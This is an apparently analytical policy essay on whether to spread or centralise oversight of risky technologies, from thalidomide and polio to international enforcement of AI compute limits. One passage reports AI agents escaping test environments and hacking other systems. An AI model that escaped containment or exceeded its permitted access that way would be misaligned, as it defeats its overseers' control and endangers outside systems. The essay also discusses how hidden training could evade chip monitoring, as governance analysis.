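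The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sleeping pill in 1957. Companies there only had to register a new medicine until licensing began in 1978, according to *History*, a page by the German drug regulator BfArM. Doctors in dozens of countries also gave thalidomide to pregnant women for morning sickness. The drug damaged the limbs and organs of at least 10,000 children, about 5,000 of them in West Germany, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*.

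In September 1960 the American company Merrell asked the FDA for permission to sell the drug. The historian Warsh (2018) recounts that glowing reports from Europe made the application look routine, so the FDA gave it to Frances Kelsey, its newest medical officer. At the time, a drug was approved automatically if the agency did not reject it within sixty days, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026).

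Kelsey read a British doctor's report of nerve damage in patients taking thalidomide, and asked Merrell for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy. Merrell was still waiting for approval in November 1961, when the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz reported that the drug seemed to cause birth defects.

Some Americans received the drug despite the FDA's resistance. *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that Merrell had already given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors for supposed trials. About 20,000 patients took them, including at least 207 pregnant women, 17 of whom had babies with defects. Canada had licensed the drug and had at least 56 cases, according to Time's *The Thalidomide Disaster*. The United States had about ten times as many people, so the Canadian rate would have meant roughly 560 American cases. Both counts are early and incomplete,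 but Kelsey probably spared hundreds of children.

This is a clear example of redundancy, though the American decision was not fully independent. Kelsey's suspicions came from the experience of patients abroad, so the United States benefited from a mistake other countries had already made. India also benefited, cancelling an importer's licence because of toxic effects recorded abroad, according to *A history of thalidomide in India*.

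Differences between countries also helped doctors identify the cause. When the American cardiologist Helen Taussig investigated the German cases in early 1962, she found that the children of American servicemen seemed unaffected. According to Scientific American, US army hospitals did not use thalidomide. If every hospital in Germany had followed the same policy, doctors would not have had this comparison.

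Caution also had a downside. Congress responded to thalidomide in 1962 with a law requiring companies to prove that new drugs worked. The FDA had been approving an average of 46.2 new drugs a year, and in the following decade the average fell to 15.7. Some of the missing drugs were probably useless, but others might have helped people. If a single world regulator were too cautious, it would be hard to tell, because no other country would have patients doing better on the drugs it had refused.

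### What polycentric governance can teach

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying polycentric systems, in which many centres of decision-making act independently. In *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009), she argued that governments should not wait for one global climate policy, and that cities, firms and countries could start cutting emissions immediately and learn from one another's errors.

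Ostrom's evidence includes a study of 178 groups of forest users in 12 countries. Forests were in better condition where the local group regularly watched for rule-breaking and punished it. This held regardless of the group's social capital (the trust and ties among its members), its dependence on the forest, or whether it had a formal organisation. The researchers could discover this only because some groups enforced their rules more regularly than others. However, the study shows a correlation, which may arise because people with a healthy forest have more reason to guard it.

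The best size for an authority also depends on the job. Researchers who studied American police in the 1970s found no case where a large centralised department outperformed smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods. But metropolitan areas were more efficient when only a few organisations ran the crime laboratories and radio systems.

Ostrom admits that independent policies have serious problems. A strict rule in one place can push emissions to another, which climate researchers call leakage. Incompatible rules can discourage investment in new technology, and some governments free-ride on the efforts of the rest. She does not dispute the need for global climate policy, and in the definition of polycentric order she uses, independent units act "within a general system of rules". Her work is therefore better evidence for having many regulators under some common rules than for having thousands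 of jurisdictions with no common rules.

Climate policy is also relatively safe to experiment with. A city whose policy fails emits a little more carbon, and other governments can watch for years before deciding what to copy. With pathogens or AI, the first failed policy could itself cause a disaster by letting a pathogen or an AI system escape.

### A vaccine boycott that spread polio

In July 2003 five states in northern Nigeria began suspending polio vaccination because of rumours that the vaccine contained HIV or made girls infertile. Four resumed within a few months, but Kano held out for about a year. Ghinai, Willott and colleagues (2013), in *Listening to the rumours*, reviewed published and unpublished accounts of the boycott and interviewed several people involved.

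Nigeria's polio cases rose from 202 in 2002 to 1,143 in 2006. Nigerian strains of the virus spread across Africa and beyond, and responding to the outbreaks cost the global eradication programme more than $500 million. The boycott does not explain every case, because northern Nigeria's health services were already weak and only 4% of children there had received all their routine vaccines in 2003.

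Kano's governor said it was better to lose a few children to polio than to risk making huge numbers of girls infertile. If the vaccine had caused infertility, his refusal would have looked like Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide. Both officials distrusted a product that many other countries were using, but Kelsey was right. If she had been wrong, the main harm would have been that Americans went without a sleeping pill, whereas the governor's mistake endangered children in other countries.

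Still, a stronger central authority might not have prevented the boycott. Ghinai and colleagues say that the international programme's top-down approach alienated local leaders. People in Kano also remembered a 1996 drug trial by the American company Pfizer, allegedly run without proper consent, during which several children died. The governor relented after officials negotiated with him directly and let the state buy vaccine from Indonesia, a mostly Muslim country. Kano later piloted methods that other parts of Nigeria and other countries adopted, according to *The global poliovirus eradication initiatives in Kano state, Nigeria*. Local leaders needed some freedom in how they pursued the shared goal of vaccinating children.

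### The risk of a lasting world tyranny

The economist Bryan Caplan makes the strongest case for refuge in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Totalitarian governments, which try to control nearly every part of life, usually to serve an official ideology, killed tens of millions of people in the twentieth century. None of the worst lasted long in its most extreme form, and Caplan asks whether that was luck.

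Succession was the weak point of totalitarian regimes such as Stalin's and Mao's. Both men held power until they died, even while millions of people starved, and conditions eased only when less committed leaders took over. Caplan thinks those successors moderated mainly because they could compare their own countries with a freer and richer world. Senior officials travelled abroad and lost faith in their own system.

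A regime could close its borders, but then it would fall behind countries that kept learning, and one of them might eventually overthrow it. A totalitarian world government could stagnate without losing to a rival, and its officials would have nothing better to compare it with. Its subjects would also be unable to leave. Somin (2017) stresses this danger too in *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*.

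Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and last for at least another 1,000. His estimate is 0.1% if the number of countries does not fall and 25% if it falls to one. On these figures, political unification adds almost 25 percentage points of risk, so it would be worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of equally bad disasters by more than that.

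Caplan admits that these numbers involve a lot of guesswork, and they are less convincing than the mechanism. In a 2008 Econlib post, he says he has never lost a night's sleep over the danger. *Stable totalitarianism*, a later overview, ranks it somewhat below the most urgent global problems because a regime would have to take several unlikely steps, first dominating much of the world and then entrenching itself.

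Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people better than today's system, because it could stop a tyrant from taking over. Caplan replied that any world government would probably start out democratic, and that the danger is what it might become later. Bostrom also suggested that a country with a breakthrough in AI might subjugate the rest. Caplan doubted that anyone could keep such a breakthrough to themselves for long enough. Rivals now catch up within months, but nobody knows how long a lead a conqueror would need.

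That second possibility weakens the case for very small jurisdictions. Caplan's 0.1% applies if the number of countries has not fallen, but dividing the world into 10,000 territories does not guarantee that they will stay separate. A large army could conquer city-states one at a time unless they had a common defence.

Caplan fears that exaggerated predictions of doom will become the excuse for a world government, a warning that applies directly to AI. He also notes that people in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. A world AI authority that punished critics could likewise miss signs of an accident it was set up to prevent.

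A world government could try to guard against this by creating rival agencies and independent courts, which would catch many honest mistakes. They would be less reliable against a deliberate takeover, because whoever controlled the government could replace the judges, as the Honduran Congress did in 2012. In a world of many jurisdictions, foreign governments would also act as a check, and they would be harder to remove than judges.

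### When every regulator asks the same AI

The safety of numbers would shrink if regulators around the world relied on the same few AI models to review applications. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how much a crowd of AI forecasters is worth when its members make similar errors. If *N* forecasters have an average correlation of *ρ* between their errors, the effective number of independent forecasters is:

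*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

Ten copies of one model had a correlation of 0.70, which made them equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using different models reduced the correlation to 0.40, which made ten forecasters equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. By the same formula, 100 regulators with a correlation of 0.40 would be equivalent to only about 2.5 independent ones. The experiment used mostly small models and questions about common misconceptions, so the exact figures may not apply to regulation.

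Larger studies have found similar results. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

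Random choice may be too low a baseline for expected agreement, because some wrong answers are tempting enough to fool independent experts too. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that any measurement of excess agreement depends on what the researcher counts as independence. But if every reviewer finds the same false reassurance convincing, a regulator faces much the same danger whatever the reason for their agreement.

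Each regulator may also have good reason to choose the same model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 finding that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off through correlated failures. Regulators could keep some independence by using different models, employing their own experts and demanding original data from the developer, as Kelsey demanded from Merrell.

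### Which decisions to spread

A minimum standard that applies everywhere can still leave countries free to set stricter rules. A standard that required evidence of safety in pregnancy would have protected German families from thalidomide and still left Kelsey free to ask for more evidence. If German approval had bound the United States, she could not have held the drug back. Rules that force every country to accept the most permissive country's approval are therefore much more dangerous than rules that set a minimum.

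A common regulatory floor rules out experiments with looser rules, and some of those are valuable. For example, British doctors learned about a risk of mitochondrial donation from a trial in Athens. A common floor is easiest to justify for harms that cross borders and that nobody can reverse in time, because people would learn from a failed experiment too late to undo the damage.

| Decision | Better spread or common? | Reason |
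|---|---|---|
| How schools, hospitals and courts use AI | Spread | Most mistakes stay local, and others can compare results |
| Whether to require more testing than the minimum | Spread | A cautious regulator may catch what the others missed |
| Whether a frontier model is dangerous | Several independent assessors, any of whom can block it | They may notice different dangers |
| Whether to publish the weights of a model that could help start a pandemic | Common | One release affects everyone, and nobody can recall the copies |
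| Who may criticise the common authority or shelter its critics | Spread | People need somewhere to expose its mistakes |

The last row can apply to companies as well as people, as Austria's reported offer to Anthropic during its dispute with the Pentagon suggests. But a country can shelter a critic of an AI limit without letting that critic train a model above the limit.

Caplan would worry that even a narrow authority might grow. He describes how a world environmental agency could end up running much of its members' economic policy, because so much of the economy affects the environment. An AI authority could grow in the same way, especially if enforcing a limit came to require inspecting every small collection of chips. Independent governments would have the best chance of resisting that growth by keeping their own courts, police and budgets and giving the common body only the powers it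 needed to enforce the floor.

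## What is the least central coordination that could enforce AI limits?

Governments could jointly enforce an AI limit while leaving most of the work to national regulators. Enforcement involves five jobs that need different amounts of central power.

| Job | Least arrangement that could work |
|---|---|
| Agree a narrow limit | A small group: the states with frontier developers and those that make the chips |
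| Know where large compute is | Matching national laws and one shared register |
| Inspect | National regulators at most sites, and foreign inspectors where rivals distrust each other |
| Impose consequences on outsiders | Matching national trade laws, tied to a common list |
| Respond quickly to a breach | The state where it happens or, if that state refuses, a few capable states acting under rules agreed beforehand |

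A common body would keep the register and publish the list, while national governments would handle fines, arrests and shutdowns. Limits are harder to enforce on great powers, because neither the United States nor China would trust the other's claims about its data centres.

Any group of countries that could enforce AI limits has to include both the United States and China. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they expect another developer would catch up in a couple of years.

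### Certifying jurisdictions

The most decentralised of the detailed designs comes from Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify governments instead of companies:

1. Members agree on minimum standards for AI developers and data centres.
2. Each government puts the standards into its own law and supervises its own companies.
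3. The organisation checks whether each government has the necessary laws and enforces them, much as the FATF does before it compiles its financial blacklists.
4. Members ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and stop selling those jurisdictions advanced chips.

Civil aviation already works this way. The UN's aviation agency sets safety standards and audits governments but does not ground planes. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries meet those standards, and can bar a country's airlines from the United States if the country does not meet them.

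The organisation could also refuse to certify any government that failed to apply the trade bans. Each government is normally tempted to leave punishing a defector to the others, but under this rule they would have to cooperate to let the defector off. Like the minimum tax's backstop, the rule would make staying outside less profitable.

Trager and colleagues deliberately leave out military AI, so a government could protect a dangerous project by calling it military. They also cite Hoffman and colleagues (2022) as evidence that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to work. That study found that treaties about trade and finance usually achieved their aims, while most others did not. But a trade treaty's success at increasing trade is only weak evidence that trade bans would make a safety treaty work.

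### How trade rules helped protect the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is better evidence. Its members agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and to stop trading in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. They later banned imports from non-members of some products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators.

Suppose the small state that stood to gain $990 million by hosting a banned project would lose $3 billion if every other country stopped trading with it. If only treaty members stop trading with it, and they account for a fifth of its trade, it loses $600 million and still profits from staying out. Once members account for more than a third of its trade, it loses more than it gains.

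A trade ban by a few small members would achieve little. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least 11 countries, representing two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled, had ratified it. By 2009 every UN member had joined. Trade restrictions helped, but chemical companies had also developed substitutes, and richer members paid many of the costs of poorer ones.

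Governments also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a banned solvent. In 1993 they decided this was not feasible. The same problem would affect a ban on products that rely on uncertified AI. Customs officers cannot tell which model helped to design a car, and a model's answers can cross a border without passing through customs.

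Membership in the Montreal Protocol did not guarantee compliance either. In 2018, Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, even though China was a member. Emissions fell after the discovery. Scientists could detect this violation by sampling the air, but that method would not reveal a secret AI training run.

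### Agencies modelled on nuclear inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) gives most countries access to peaceful nuclear technology in return for a promise not to build a bomb. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a similar agency and treaty for AI. An International AI Agency would check national regulation, and only states that passed could import advanced chips.

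Belfield thinks AI may suit this approach better than nuclear technology does. Each dual-use good that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making an AI chip have only one to three.

MIRI's draft treaty is much stricter. The table compares the three designs. Training is measured in FLOP, the number of calculations a computer performs.

| | Trager and colleagues | Belfield | Scher and colleagues |
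|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Minimum standards for models that could endanger public safety, with no fixed number | Extra scrutiny above 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold meant to rise | A ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, and approval and monitoring above 10²² |
| Members | A small group at first, then any state that qualifies | Allies first, through their national AI safety institutes, then others | The United States and China at first, each with a veto, then as many states as possible |
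| Checks | National regulators, audited by the organisation | National regulators, data centre audits and a chip register | Inspectors wherever there are more than 16 H100s or their equivalent, plus national intelligence |
| Outsiders | No chips, and no sales of AI products to members | No advanced chips | No chips or chipmaking equipment, then sanctions and, if needed, direct disruption |

A lower limit requires far more inspection. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and a real training run might achieve half that. At that rate, about 26,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, but 260 could complete one of 10²⁴. Inspectors could concentrate on large data centres to enforce the higher limit, but they would have to look inside ordinary office buildings to enforce the lower one.

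Scher and colleagues choose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous. Their treaty would let people keep using existing models but not train new ones on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also restrict research on more efficient training, since better methods would let a developer build a more capable model within the limit.

Nuclear inspection is a poor model for responding quickly, because when the IAEA finds a violation, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council, where the great powers often disagree. The MIRI draft would let the head of its technical body change the limits immediately for 30 days in an emergency, after which the United States and China would both have to agree. Changing the limits quickly helps when a danger is new, but someone would still have to turn off the computers.

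### Registering chips and checking where they are

Governments could start to register chips without waiting for a treaty. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to control than data or software because officials can find it, count it and deny access to it. Few companies make the chips, so governments could keep a record of each one from the factory onward.

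Belfield describes how such a system could develop. Each advanced chip would get a unique number, and its owner would report every sale. Auditors would then visit a random sample of sites. If a company had registered 10,000 chips but secretly moved 1,000 elsewhere, an auditor who asked to see 50 chips at random would have a 99.5% chance of picking at least one missing chip.

A chip could also help prove its location. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip returns a coded signal to a known server within ten milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres of that server. The check cannot locate a chip that stops responding, but it can alert inspectors to look for the chip.

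Other methods would control what a chip does. Manufacturers could limit how many chips can connect at high speed, or require several parties to approve a large training run before the chips start it. Sastry and colleagues warn that some of these ideas still need basic research. Scher and colleagues think inspectors would need physical access at first, and would have to find the chips that companies already own. A register that covered only new chips would miss a secret project using old ones.

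Relatively few governments would need to change their laws at first. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins counted the sites where six large cloud companies rented out AI chips in October 2023. They found 101 sites in only 30 countries and territories, with 49 of the sites in the United States and China. The count is old, and it leaves out companies' private data centres and some types of chip. If only those 30 countries and territories imposed limits, companies could build new data centres elsewhere.

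### What market access misses

A market-access condition works best on a company that has something to sell. The European Union's AI Act allows a strong one. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web.

But a developer can use a model inside its own laboratory for months without selling it. During that time, the model could escape or help build a more dangerous successor. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market.

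This exemption became important after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. The Next Web reports that some lawyers think the exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

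The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and the Commission could argue that the agents' attacks on real computers fall into that category. However, the Act defines such testing as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, so a court could decide that an accidental escape does not count.

European lawmakers could close part of the gap by making access to their market depend on how a company develops all its models, including those it doesn't release. Certifying jurisdictions would have a similar effect, since a government could lose its certificate for tolerating a dangerous project even if the project had no product. A company that earns €10 billion a year in Europe would have a strong reason to comply, but a company with no European customers wouldn't, so other governments would have to control the chips it needs.

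### When a weak rule lowers safety

Agreeing on a weak limit first could reduce safety, even if it seems the easiest way to start. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a weak rule can make a product less safe than no rule. In the paper's model, one company creates a general-purpose AI system and a second adapts it for customers. Both spend money on safety, and they share the revenue.

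Suppose each unit of safety brings in $2 million, which the companies split equally. Each company's cost, in millions of dollars, is the square of the number of units it adds. The table compares three sets of rules.

| Rule | Creator adds | Adapter adds | Final safety | Creator earns | Adapter earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | $750,000 | $750,000 |
| Adapter must deliver at least 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | $900,000 | $90,000 |
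| Creator must reach 1 and adapter 2 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | $1 million | $1 million |

In the second row, the creator stops spending on safety because it knows the adapter has to meet the standard anyway. The adapter does just enough to comply, and the product is less safe than it would have been without the rule. In the third row, each company can count on the other to do its share, so both earn more and the product is twice as safe.

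The result concerns companies in a supply chain, not countries. It also depends on customers paying more for safety, which they may not do when the victims are strangers. Still, a government that regulates only how local firms use a foreign model could have the same problem, because the foreign developer could leave the safety work to those firms. A limited agreement should therefore be strict about the few things it covers, and apply to both the developer and those who sell its model.

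### A haven, a great power and a hidden project

The table gives a rough judgement of how each design would cope with three kinds of defection.

| Design | Small haven | Defecting great power | Cheap hidden development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification with trade limits | Strong if the haven needs trade or chips | Weak | Mostly misses it |
| Nuclear-style agency with chip controls | Strong, except for chips already there | Weak | Misses runs below its threshold |
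| Chip register and location checks | Strong against large sites | Gives warning if the state cooperates | Works only while the project needs many chips |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Strong | Depends on how the other great power responds | Best of the four, but the most intrusive |

A small haven is the easiest case because it needs chips from other countries, just as shipowners subject to port inspections need foreign ports. Members could refuse to sell it chips without its consent. The main risk is still that a haven will stock up on chips before it defects.

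None of the four designs can force a great power to comply. The NPT has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China would have to agree to a surprise inspection, so either could apparently block one at its own sites. Each would have to rely partly on its own satellites and spies.

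An agreement between the two could still last if each expected cheating to end it. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 a year to each country and an unrestrained race is worth 4. A country that secretly cheats gets 30 a year until the other notices, after which both race. Over ten years, complying is worth 100. Cheating is worth 66 if the other country notices after one year and 92 after two, but 118 after three. Inspectors would therefore need to find violations much faster than scientists found the illegal CFC-11. This reasoning fails if a short lead in AI could give one country permanent dominance, because the other could no longer punish it.

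These designs can work only for a limited time, because chip controls become less effective at preventing hidden development as training becomes more efficient. The MIRI draft lets anyone own 16 H100s without monitoring. Running at half their peak speed, those chips would need four years to complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP. If the compute needed for the same result fell tenfold each year, then after two years they could match that run in about 15 days. If it fell threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, they would need a little over five months.

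One proposal is to restrict the research that makes training cheaper. Its proponents estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Inspectors would interview them and protect whistleblowers.

### Who would control the controllers?

A government could use chip monitoring to spy on companies or punish a developer that supported its opponents. The risks that Sastry and colleagues list include threats to privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and the concentration of power. They recommend leaving small amounts of compute alone, using monitoring methods that protect privacy, and reviewing the controls regularly. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP fits this advice much better than a rule that covers any collection of more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

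Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty could help authoritarian governments, but think an unrestricted race is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That is a serious danger, but the treaty's inspectors might still abuse the secrets they learn. Trager and colleagues, who note that some states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn about nuclear technology, suggest letting national regulators deal with companies. That could leave the inspectors with fewer secrets to abuse.

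Critics also fear a cartel. If the leading companies agree to slow down, they can spend less on developing new models while customers have no better alternative. Rules can also protect them from competition. A compliance bill of $200 million a year is 0.4% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales, but 40% for one with $500 million.

A high compute threshold answers part of this objection, because it exempts every company too small to reach it. A cap on capability would even help smaller rivals catch up with the leaders. But the leaders should not choose the threshold or decide who gets permission to exceed it. Governments could publish their reasons, let smaller developers appeal, and make the limit expire unless legislators renew it.

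### What the 2026 proposals leave unenforced

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,200 signatures by the end of the month, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The article also reported a growing belief among AI leaders that a slowdown might be necessary but that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. The letter warned that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace (quoted in Fortune, 2026), and called on the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The signatories wanted to prepare for a slowdown rather than start one, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and they left all five enforcement jobs for later.

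President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord in late September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as telling companies to press ahead and police themselves. A company that broke such an agreement would mainly risk its reputation.

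Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants binding American law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five elements:

- companies assess the risks of their models
- outsiders test the models and audit the companies
- evaluators work inside the laboratories
- a speed limit prevents AI from rapidly building its own successors
- the government can control the pace at the frontier, including by blocking risky training.

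Under the speed limit, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic already applies a 14-day version. The rule would cover models that never leave the laboratory, which restricting market access alone would not.

But an American law would not bind Chinese developers, and two 90-day waits would use up the six-month American lead that Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025. In an earlier essay, Amodei also called for coordination with China and continued export controls. He rejects a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

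Several other developers supported that earlier essay, but White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that policymakers could not agree on a response. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reports that the November proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the proposals "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

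On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. Each company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before it passed the next threshold. They want to measure progress by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) had reported his idea a week earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower score.

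A single number would make a limit easier to write down, but Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied that companies could easily game this one and that it misses much of what makes a model capable. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. They do say that OpenAI's pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, which is a good reason to doubt that companies would keep to a limit without outside enforcement.

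The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, made the broadest proposal the same day. The Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes both the United States and China, but governments would still have to turn these principles into a limit, an inspection system and penalties. Argentina, whose president has promised not to regulate AI, is also a member, but Taiwan, which makes almost every leading AI chip, is not.
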